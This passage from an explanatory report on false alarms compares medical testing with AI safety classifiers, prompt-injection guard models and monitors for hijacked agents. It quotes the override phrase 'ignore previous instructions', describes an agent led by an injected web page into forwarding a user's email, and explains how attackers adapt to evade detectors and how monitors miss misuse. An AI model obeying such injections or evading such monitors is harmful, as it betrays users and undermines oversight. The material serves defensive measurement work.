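Results from elsewhere predicted local performance poorly. In one case, they suggested that a model's answers would match the local labels 97.0% of the time, but only 60.2% did. The researchers then used 200 local labels to estimate the match rate separately for each finding and each answer ("present" or "absent"). They blended each local rate with a typical rate, so that three answers that were correct by chance would not count as 100% reliability. For MedGemma at MIMIC-CXR, this reduced the average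 error in the estimates from 0.366, using a single rate across all institutions, to 0.078.

Two hundred labels are still too few to measure false alarms precisely. The method's 95% intervals contained the true result only 87.0% of the time, and only 82.0% for "present" answers. The labels were also doubtful, because a reader who checked 150 of the X-rays agreed only moderately with the labels (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

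### Report missed cases beside false alarms

MedGemma's false-positive rate on the PadChest X-rays was zero because it never reported a finding. Auditors who counted only false alarms would have rated it perfect. Its accuracy would also have looked high, since no finding was present in more than 9.3% of the X-rays.

Every audit should therefore report missed cases as well as false alarms, by giving the numbers of true and false positives and negatives at a threshold chosen in advance. Chalkidou and colleagues recommend the same. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* tried to reconstruct these counts and found that many studies do not give enough detail to do so.

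An auditor can also use the counts to compare the false alarms a repair avoids with the cases it misses. Suppose the hospital in the invented example raises its threshold, and the false-positive rate falls from 6.2% to 2.5% while sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. Among 10,000 patients at 2% prevalence, this avoids 363 false alarms and misses 40 more people with the disease. The change is an improvement only if a missed case does less than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

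Missed cases are hard to find when the disease is rare. Suppose the prevalence is 0.1%, and doctors check 1,000 unflagged patients and find no disease. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of unflagged patients could still have it. This is higher than the prevalence, so the detector could be missing every positive.

A set of confirmed positives gives a far better estimate of the miss rate. If the detector misses none of 100, its miss rate is probably below 3%. But the set must include mild cases and cases that doctors initially overlooked, or the audit will measure only how well the detector finds disease that doctors already find. For breast screening, Chalkidou and colleagues recommend following women after a negative result for long enough to include cancers that appear before their next screening.

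## Safety classifiers that flag harmless requests

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, is harmful. Companies usually run one alongside a chatbot and block whatever it flags. Blocking a student's chemistry homework is a false positive. Such errors have mostly the same causes as false positives in scans and blood tests. The main difference is how cases are labeled. A doctor can check a suspected clot with a better test, but there is no such test for whether a request is harmful. The company defines what counts as harmful in a written policy, so changing the policy can turn a correct flag into a false positive.

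### From a written policy to a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds its classifiers. Developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed content. For a classifier that detects chemical weapons requests, the forbidden list included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list covered ordinary chemistry, such as how soap or fireworks work, and ordinary requests on other subjects. It also covered harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to make a fake ID, because the classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons requests.

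A language model without safety training then writes requests and replies for the categories on both lists. The developers make more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. They add a pool of ordinary harmless queries, train the classifier on everything, and choose a threshold.

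| Step | Counterpart in a diagnostic data set |
|---|---|
| Policy that lists forbidden and allowed content | Definition of the disease, including its cut-off |
| Synthetic harmful requests | Confirmed cases, often textbook ones |
| Synthetic requests on allowed but related subjects | Look-alike negatives |
| Pool of ordinary queries | Healthy controls |
| Category that the language model was writing for | Reference standard |
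| Threshold set on ordinary conversations | Threshold set on unselected patients |

The result is a case-control data set, with positives and negatives from separate sources. It can also contain wrong labels. If the language model writes something innocuous under a forbidden heading, the classifier learns to treat such text as harmful. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out refusals and off-topic replies. They also left out one set of "benign" examples because its closeness to the forbidden categories made the labels unreliable.

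They set the thresholds using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench. This makes the share of harmful examples in the training set almost irrelevant, because if an excess of them raises every score, the threshold rises too.

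A classifier's policy determines which of its flags count as errors. This classifier's instructions required it to flag any conversation in which a user teaches the chatbot a cipher, whatever the cipher conceals, because attackers use ciphers to hide harmful answers. If a child teaches the chatbot a secret alphabet, the flagged conversation is therefore a true positive, and blocking the child does not count toward the false-positive rate.

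### Guard models that react to the word "ignore"

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text where an AI model will read it, such as on a web page, to make the model abandon its instructions. A typical attack begins "ignore previous instructions". Guard models are small classifiers that check text for such attacks before it reaches the main model. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that several guard models flagged text as an attack just for containing words like "ignore". These models could flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

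Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this error, which they call over-defence. They compared word frequencies in attacks and in harmless prompts, then used a language model and three human raters to select 113 words typical of attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third containing one of these words, a third containing two and a third containing three.

| Guard model | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
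|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard flagged 99% of the harmless sentences with trigger words, but a low threshold could explain most of that result, because the model also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless prompts. ProtectAIv2 is a clearer example of trigger words raising the false positive rate, since it flagged three times as large a share of the sentences with trigger words as of ordinary prompts.

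Li and Liu reduced over-defence in their own model, InjecGuard, by adding training data. After a first round of training, they gave the model each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the model flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens. Li and Liu added these sentences to a training set of 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 attacks, and retrained the model from scratch.

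Adding the new negatives cut the share of NotInject sentences flagged from 35.7% to 12.7% and raised the share of attacks caught from 76.0% to 77.4%. Raising the threshold would have reduced both shares, so the new negatives must have improved the ranking. In the Mayo Clinic experiment, training on the whole spectrum of patients barely improved the ranking. When Li and Liu added 435 positive examples to cover attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets, the share of NotInject sentences flagged rose from 24.8% to 35.7%.

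The proportion of attacks in the training data also affects false alarms. About a fifth of the training examples were attacks. If one input in a thousand is an attack in actual use, the prior-shift correction lowers a score of 0.5 to about 0.4%, so a threshold of 0.5 would cause many false alarms even without any bias towards trigger words.

### Whether the improvement carries over to other prompts

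The same language model wrote InjecGuard's extra training sentences and the NotInject test sentences, from the same instructions. Li and Liu stress that they did not train InjecGuard on NotInject, but the test still could not show how the classifier would handle harmless text from other sources.

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tested guard models on prompts for six applications, including a travel assistant and a Python coding assistant. The harmless prompts contained trigger words from NotInject. InjecGuard reportedly flagged 0.9% of the harmless Python prompts but 98% to 99.7% of those for the other five applications.

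These five results probably come from a mistake in the evaluation. In the same applications, InjecGuard reportedly missed 98% to 100% of the attacks. Reversing its answers would produce an almost perfect detector, which suggests that the evaluation swapped the two labels. The results for another guard model, Fmops, also look reversed. In Li and Liu's tests, it flagged 94% of NotInject and caught 94% of attacks, but in *CAPTURE* it flagged nothing.

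The results for ProtectAIv2 are more believable. It flagged 27% of the harmless Python prompts and 82% of the harmless travel prompts, so a guard model's false-positive rate can vary widely between applications. Kholkar and Ahuja also trained their own models, called CaptureGuard, on prompts for three of the applications. Each flagged at most 2.1% of the harmless prompts in its own application and missed almost no attacks. But CaptureGuard flagged 21% of the prompts in NotInject, compared with InjecGuard's 12.7%, even though CaptureGuard's training prompts used NotInject's trigger words. Each method worked best on harmless prompts like the ones its developers had added.

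Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested whether false alarms fall when the training data includes look-alike negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They trained three detectors and compared them with four existing ones, including newer versions of PromptGuard and Llama Guard. The harmless test prompts came from a curated set that imitates the form of attacks and from public collections restricted to security-related subjects. Adding look-alike negatives nearly eliminated false alarms on the curated prompts but left most of those on the public ones. Adding more of the same kind did not close the gap. Shire and Kim did not try look-alikes resembling the public prompts, so their results don't show whether those would work.

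The usual accuracy measure, F1, did not reveal the problem. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect score is 1. One detector scored above 0.98 on test data similar to its training data, yet it flagged about a third of the public security-related prompts. These prompts were deliberately chosen to be hard, so the false-positive rate should be lower in ordinary traffic.

Shire and Kim also tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained, with five training runs for the two based on neural networks. No threshold met both of their targets, an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. Even at the most favourable thresholds, the detectors flagged between 23% and 28% of the public prompts on average. The false positives therefore probably came from what the detectors had learned rather than from a badly chosen threshold.

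In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated some of these learned associations by changing one feature of a harmless prompt at a time. Inserting one word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", raised false refusals by up to 50%, while a random technical term of similar length had no such effect.

The position of a question mattered too. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave it to a Llama 3 chatbot that had extra training against injections. It refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones. Without the extra training, it refused 0.5% and 4%. Attacks in such training data often come at the end of a prompt, so the chatbot had probably learned to treat text there as an attack, much as the COVID-19 detectors had learned to recognize where an X-ray came from.

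Newer general-purpose guard models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 2.7% of those with three. The corresponding rates were 0% and 3.5% for Qwen3Guard, and 1.8% and 10.6% for Granite. This is weak evidence of progress, because these models screen for harmful content in general rather than injections specifically. In 2024, Llama Guard 3 already flagged only one of the 339 sentences, but it also missed more than 70% of the attacks.

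### Constitutional Classifiers, from 44% to 0.05%

Refusals fell much more with Anthropic's own classifiers. The first version, a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (January 2026) reported a system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that flagged 0.05%.

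| System | Policy | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | CBRN weapons | About 44% |
| Improved method (Sharma and colleagues) | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% |
| Improved method (Sharma and colleagues) | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Earlier design, rebuilt (Cunningham and colleagues) | CBRN weapons | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply together (Cunningham and colleagues) | CBRN weapons | 0.038% |
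| Two classifiers in sequence (Cunningham and colleagues) | CBRN weapons | 0.036% |
| Final system (Cunningham and colleagues) | CBRN weapons | 0.050% |

The largest drop, from 44% to 1.74%, has several possible causes. Sharma and colleagues had set the prototype's thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible. For the improved version, they greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, recalibrated the thresholds, added training data and rewrote examples in more ways. They do not report how much each change contributed.

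The 0.38-point figure comes from a classifier with a narrower policy, which may explain some of the further drop. The figure is also imprecise, since it equals only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, notes that the increase was not statistically significant.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop and presents it alongside the system's new architecture. In the final system, a first classifier that needs little compute reads the numbers that Claude computes internally while answering. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more compute, much as a patient with a positive screening test gets a second test before treatment. The system refuses only if the combined score is high enough, so the first classifier can flag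 many harmless requests without causing refusals.

But most of the reduction appears even without this architecture. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design, with separate classifiers for requests and replies, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. They had set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a stricter limit than Sharma and colleagues had used. The remaining drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, is small, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

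The new architecture was meant to catch more attacks at a similar refusal rate. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the rebuilt earlier design, and only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the final system. The earlier rate would have produced about four in that many attempts, so chance could explain part of the improvement. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the test questions between the two tests.

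The best evidence for the effect of the training data comes from an experiment by Sharma and colleagues. They retrained the chemical weapons classifiers without the synthetic examples from the allowed list, but kept the pool of ordinary harmless queries. Including the synthetic examples had improved jailbreak detection by more than 40%. Harmless examples can help a classifier catch harmful ones because, if it learns to give ordinary chemistry a low score, developers can lower the threshold without refusing more harmless requests. They could also keep detection the same and refuse fewer harmless requests.

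The allowed examples came from three groups: ordinary chemistry, ordinary requests on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. Removing any one group made the classifiers worse. In preliminary tests, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding categories that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the allowed list and retraining, but they don't report the size of the reduction.

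Outside contractors wrote the pool of ordinary queries, and they may not have thought of the odd or alarming things that real users ask for legitimate reasons. Using WildChat to set the threshold limits how often such requests lead to refusals overall, but it does not teach the classifier to recognize them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

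As with the Pap smear, the false positive rate can be low on average but high for some groups. The classifiers that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points overall raised it by 3.4 points on WildChat conversations about chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors while detecting jailbreaks equally well, so part of the problem was limited knowledge of chemistry.

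The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, including any that were harmful. It is therefore close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but it does not give the precision. The system would flag 500 out of a million queries, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged queries were harmful.

### The biology classifier for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 "with almost all biology queries blocked" (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Opus 5, a less capable model, answered the blocked queries instead. Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it did not want to delay the release until it had a more precise classifier.

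This can be a reasonable choice under the rule for setting thresholds, because a weaker answer is a small harm and helping to build a biological weapon could be a catastrophic one. If one missed request were as bad as a million unnecessary switches to Opus 5, it would make sense to block any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. But Anthropic did not publish such a ratio, and the small harms add up. A founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

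Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then made new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, switches to Opus 5 on biology questions fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

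Anthropic published much less about harmful requests that the new classifier misses. It says it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm. The announcement doesn't include a miss rate, the number of test cases or results from attempted jailbreaks. An 85% reduction in blocked requests could come with no change in missed harmful requests or with a large increase.

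False alarms fell when the classifier was retrained on better-specified harmless examples, and the experiments with InjecGuard and the chemical weapons classifiers make it plausible that the new data helped. But the policy changed at the same time, and retraining changes what every score means, so the effective threshold will have changed too. Any of these changes could explain why the boundary in Anthropic's diagram moved to let more benign requests through. Since the launch version blocked nearly everything in biology, even a crude rule that allowed basic medical questions would have removed many false alarms.

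Anthropic could separate the causes by running the old and new classifiers on the same requests, with thresholds set so that both miss the same share of harmful ones. If the new classifier still raised fewer false alarms, it would be better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. If the difference disappeared, the company would only have accepted more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions.

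Better training data cannot prevent some of the remaining blocks. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may send exactly the same question about growing a virus, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic addresses this with a programme that gives verified life scientists broader access.

### Fewer false positives by allowing more

A policy change can reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, reports that the new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". The announcement attributes this partly to a new rule that lets the Fable 5.1 model search for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them.

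Suppose the old classifier blocks 100 requests a day, and the new one handles the same traffic.

| Kind of request | Blocked by old classifier | Blocked by new classifier | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 20 | 20 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Finding vulnerabilities | 30 | 0 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Other harmless work | 50 | 32 | Allowed | Allowed |

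Judged by the new policy, the old classifier raised 80 false alarms and the new one raised 32, which is 60% fewer. Judged by the old policy, the same classifiers raised 50 and 32, a drop of 36%, and the new one missed 30 requests that the old one caught. Similarly, if doctors raised the blood glucose level that defines diabetes, some patients whom a test had correctly flagged would become false positives.

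The new rule may well be right, because people who defend software need to find its weaknesses before attackers do. But the 60% does not measure how much better the classifier has become at recognizing harmless requests, and Anthropic does not say how much of it comes from the rule. According to Anthropic's technical report on the model, the safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, and testers found no critical jailbreak. It would be more informative to label one sample of requests under both policies and publish each classifier's false alarms and misses under each policy.

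## Monitoring for rare misuse, and where the medical comparison fails

A safety classifier usually judges a single request or reply, but some monitors check the record of an AI agent's whole session. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. If it reads a web page that contains a prompt injection, it may follow the attacker's instructions and, for example, forward the user's email. The monitor checks the agent's actions for signs of such a hijack.

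Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested how such monitors would perform when hijacks are rare. They began with eleven published evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. In the test sets that included normal sessions as well as attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of sessions. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six did not test the detector on data from a second source. The researchers did not follow a systematic search protocol for finding evaluations, so they may have missed some.

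In ordinary use, the share is probably much lower. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that injections found on live web pages took effect in 0.6% to 4.2% of trials, depending on the kind of language model. If 1% of sessions encountered an injection and 1% of those injections worked, attackers would hijack one session in 10,000.

### Alerts at a 2% attack rate

The main test used 831 attacked sessions, 600 ordinary ones and 225 look-alikes from AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors and set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a Meta prompt for using a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The results can be converted to any attack rate with Bayes' rule, and the table gives the alerts for 1,000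 sessions, 20 of them hijacked.

| Detector | AUROC | Hijacks caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 15 | 188 | 0.076 |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 14 | 44 | 0.238 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 17 | 217 | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 17 | 307 | 0.054 |

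Only one in 13 of the logistic regression's alerts would be correct, despite its AUROC of 0.879. If one session in 10,000 were hijacked, about one alert in 2,500 would be correct.

The mix of negatives also affected precision. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of look-alikes. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all negatives were ordinary and 0.039 if all were look-alikes. In the actual test set, look-alikes made up 27% of the negatives and caused 55% of the false alerts, much like the referred women in the Pap smear study.

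Data from a real product also suggest low precision. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.09 million web pages that a browser agent had read. The agent's injection classifier had flagged roughly 603,000 of them, and others matched suspicious text patterns. Three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained an injection, and 58,036 pages (5.3%) received at least four of the six votes. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these pages, only about one flag in ten would have been correct.

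The researchers also tested current language models as detectors, using equal numbers of pages with and without an injection. GPT-6 Astra had a higher F1 score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.916 against 0.865), but it falsely flagged 14% of the clean pages, compared with 4% for Opus 5.5. If 2% of pages contained an injection, about 12% of GPT-6 Astra's flags and 29% of Opus 5.5's would be correct. Opus 5.5 would miss about a fifth of the injections, and GPT-6 Astra about 3%. A company that chose by F1 on the balanced test would pick GPT-6 Astra, even if it couldn't handle the extra false alarms.

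### Unfamiliar tools and benchmarks

Every tool in AgentDrift's main test also appeared in its training set. To simulate a company adopting new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names during testing. With all the names hidden, the logistic regression's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the neural network's from 4.5% to 74%. Training had included no sessions with unknown tools, so the detectors had never learned to classify them. When the researchers randomly hid a fifth of the tool names during training, the neural network's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

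Detectors trained on AgentDrift failed more seriously on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which has recorded sessions from five language models. Their AUROCs were 0.47 to 0.52, no better than chance. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so most of them could learn the task from the right examples.

A detector that read the full text of each session had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.52 on AgentDojo. It had learned how AgentDrift's sessions were written, just as the COVID-19 detectors learned where an X-ray came from. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. AgentDojo has a similar flaw, because five fixed phrases appear in nearly all of its hijacked sessions and none of the ordinary ones.

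AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with either language model. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude. However, the test had only 392 ordinary sessions, and the confidence interval for the precision with Claude runs from 0.203 to 0.591. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so these results may be optimistic.

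### Checking sessions that the monitor did not flag

A company that reviews only flagged sessions cannot tell how much misuse its monitor misses, just as a hospital that verifies only positive scans cannot tell how many cases of disease its scans miss. The set of pages in *BrowseSafe++* has the same limitation, because pages became candidates only if the classifier or the text patterns picked them out.

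In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had people review every conversation in a batch, flagged or not. An automated check on an agent that takes café orders had flagged none of 100 test conversations, but the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. These were faults such as mishandled order confirmations, not misuse. The cause was also unusual, in that the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the language model that scored quality. But the company could not have learned from the flags that the check was missing defects. The formula for estimating prevalence from the share flagged also fails here, because it becomes zero divided by zero.

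Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions solves the problem in principle. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses this design to count pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports. A keyword search flags a fraction of a percent of the reports. The researchers examine every flagged report in detail and answer one simple question about each report in a random tenth of the rest. A company could do the same with a monitor's flags and use the Begg–Greenes correction to estimate the monitor's sensitivity.

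The rarer misuse is, the more unflagged sessions reviewers have to read to find the cases a monitor missed. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misuse and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows how many unflagged sessions reviewers would have to read, on average, to find ten missed cases.

| Sessions with misuse | Missed per million sessions | Reviews to find ten | Hours at five minutes each |
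|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,000 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 49,000 | 4,100 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 495,000 | 41,000 |

At the lowest rate, a company that reviewed 10,000 unflagged sessions would probably find nothing. Up to 0.03% of unflagged sessions, or about 300 per million, could still contain misuse by the 3/n rule. The monitor catches 80 cases per million, so its sensitivity could be as low as 21%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) suggests reviewing about 200 transcripts to estimate how often a violation occurs. A sample that size gives a margin of error below five percentage points for rates up to 10%, which is precise enough for common faults but not for an event that occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

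Reviewers can find more misuse with the same effort by sampling risky sessions more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and the prevalence estimate gives less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen. This keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every item has some chance of selection. The system found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

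The gain would probably be smaller among unflagged sessions, because the monitor has already removed those with the highest scores. It would also be small for any misuse that the monitor scores as almost certainly safe.

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, at about 5% of the cost of human review. But Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false. Among the unflagged sessions in the table's last row, the same labeller would report about 50 false cases for each real one, so a person would have to recheck every case it reported.

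### Where misuse differs from disease

Attackers can change their methods in response to a monitor, whereas tumours do not change their appearance in response to a new detector. A sensitivity measured on last month's attacks may therefore be wrong this month. Such changes also violate the prior-shift correction's assumption that only the proportion of each class changes, while the cases within each class look the same as before.

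*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injections after the attacks had changed. Two detectors in commercial use missed 53% to 68% of the injections that worked, and scored many of them as almost certainly safe. The missed injections worked about as often as the ones the detectors caught, whereas medical tests usually miss mild disease more often than severe disease.

The rate of misuse may also be unknown or close to zero. As with rare diseases, the share of flagged sessions is then a poor guide to the actual rate. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.008% of sessions if one in 10,000 contains misuse and 1% if none does. If there is no misuse, every alert is false, however accurate the monitor is.

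Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much clean tests, those with no harmful response, can show. Suppose a model gives harmful responses at either some rate or half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, 138 clean tests halve the odds that it is the true one. If it is one in 100,000, this takes about 139,000 clean tests. The same arithmetic applies to reviewing unflagged sessions.

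No reference test can settle what a user intended, and a reviewer who suspects the user has only the request as evidence. Hijacks are easier to judge, because the reviewer can compare the agent's actions with the user's request. In AgentDojo, a program checks whether the attacker's goal was reached. But for attacks meant to stop the agent from working, the program counts any unfinished task as a successful attack, including tasks the agent might have failed anyway.

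A written policy also determines which sessions count as positive. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, added a rule that counts an AI model's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. On one data set, two classifiers that had not been trained on this rule caught violations of it about 12 percentage points less often than violations of the rules they had been trained on. If a company adopted the new rule, its classifier's sensitivity would fall even though its users had not changed. Doctors also revise definitions of disease, but a company can change its policy at any time.

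### A budget for false alarms

These problems make a calibrated probability of harm hard to maintain, because that probability depends on how often attacks occur and what they look like. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes holding the false-positive rate constant instead. This rate depends only on benign activity, which is plentiful and, in Berlin's view, comparatively stable.

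The developer runs the detector on a large benign sample and finds the score that only one case in a thousand reaches, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% when used as the threshold. Berlin's method does this across the whole range of scores and converts them to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 means a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. The developer repeats the conversion after retraining the detector, so users can keep their thresholds. A company might block activity at the 0.1% threshold and only raise an alert at the 1% threshold.

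Low rates require large samples. To set a false-positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value, the developer needs about

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

benign cases. For a rate of 0.1%, give or take a quarter, that is 64,000.

The budget makes the reviewers' workload predictable, but not their success. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, 1,000 sessions produce:

| Sessions with misuse | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
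|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8% |

The monitor's sensitivity could fall to zero without changing the number of false alerts, so the company still has to test the monitor on known attacks and review some unflagged sessions. It also needs to keep misuse out of the benign sample. With a false-alert budget of 0.1%, 64 of the 64,000 cases in that sample score above the threshold. If one session in a thousand contained undetected misuse with high scores, those sessions could account for all 64, and the company would set the threshold too high to catch similar cases.

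Berlin tested the method on credit card transactions, not AI activity. On 139,315 legitimate transactions not used for calibration, the actual false-positive rate was within 2.3% of the target for targets from 0.1% to 10%. The calibration and test transactions were a random split of the same data set, so this result shows that the calculation works but not that benign activity stays stable.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found that a detector's false-positive rate can differ greatly between sources of harmless prompts. They set thresholds for jailbreak detectors to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it was attached to. Chance variation in a sample of 200 could explain a rate of about 8%, but not 12% or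 more. Curated prompts are easy to recognize as harmless, just as the healthy volunteers in a case-control study are easy to recognize as healthy.

This is consistent with Berlin's recommendation to calibrate on the benign activity the detector will actually face. But the company must recalibrate when its users or tools change, and recalibrating may not restore detection. Abbasi and colleagues moved their detectors to an unfamiliar domain and reset the thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions. The logistic regression's average false-positive rate fell from as much as 72% to between 22% and 31%, but at a 2% attack rate, the neural network caught only 12% to 27% of the hijacks after the reset.

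### Drift in safety classifiers

Drift is a change over time in the cases a detector receives or in how well it handles them. Several studies from 2026 tried to detect drift without labels.

Sandoval and Topcu trained small classifiers on the internal numbers of Llama Guard 3 to estimate when its verdicts were wrong. They simulated ten attack campaigns, each with a new category of harm, and steadily raised the campaign's share of traffic from zero to 30%. Their monitor detected the campaign in all 100 runs, at a median traffic share of 11.5%. By then, roughly 400 items from the campaign would have arrived. The monitor also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without a campaign. Such a monitor could reveal a large wave of attacks, but not misuse that never exceeds one session in a thousand.

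After an alarm, the researchers labelled recent cases and retrained the small classifiers. This restored performance in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, with a median of 600 labels per episode.

Drift alarms also depend on the mix of cases. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that compares the distribution of a classifier's recent scores with an earlier one. On varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless the alarm had been recalibrated on representative traffic. The test of whether the alarm detected real changes was easy, because the new cases were mostly harmful and the earlier ones benign.

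An overall measure of change can also miss a rise in misuse. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that changes in the general wording of online comments did not reveal some increases in the abuse that their classifier missed. They updated the classifier with toxic comments it was likely to miss, uncertain cases, and harmless comments it was likely to flag. On a second data set, the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 71% to 85%. Choosing those examples required correct labels, including for toxic comments that the classifier had let through. A company would have to get those labels from user reports, delayed reviews or a random sample.

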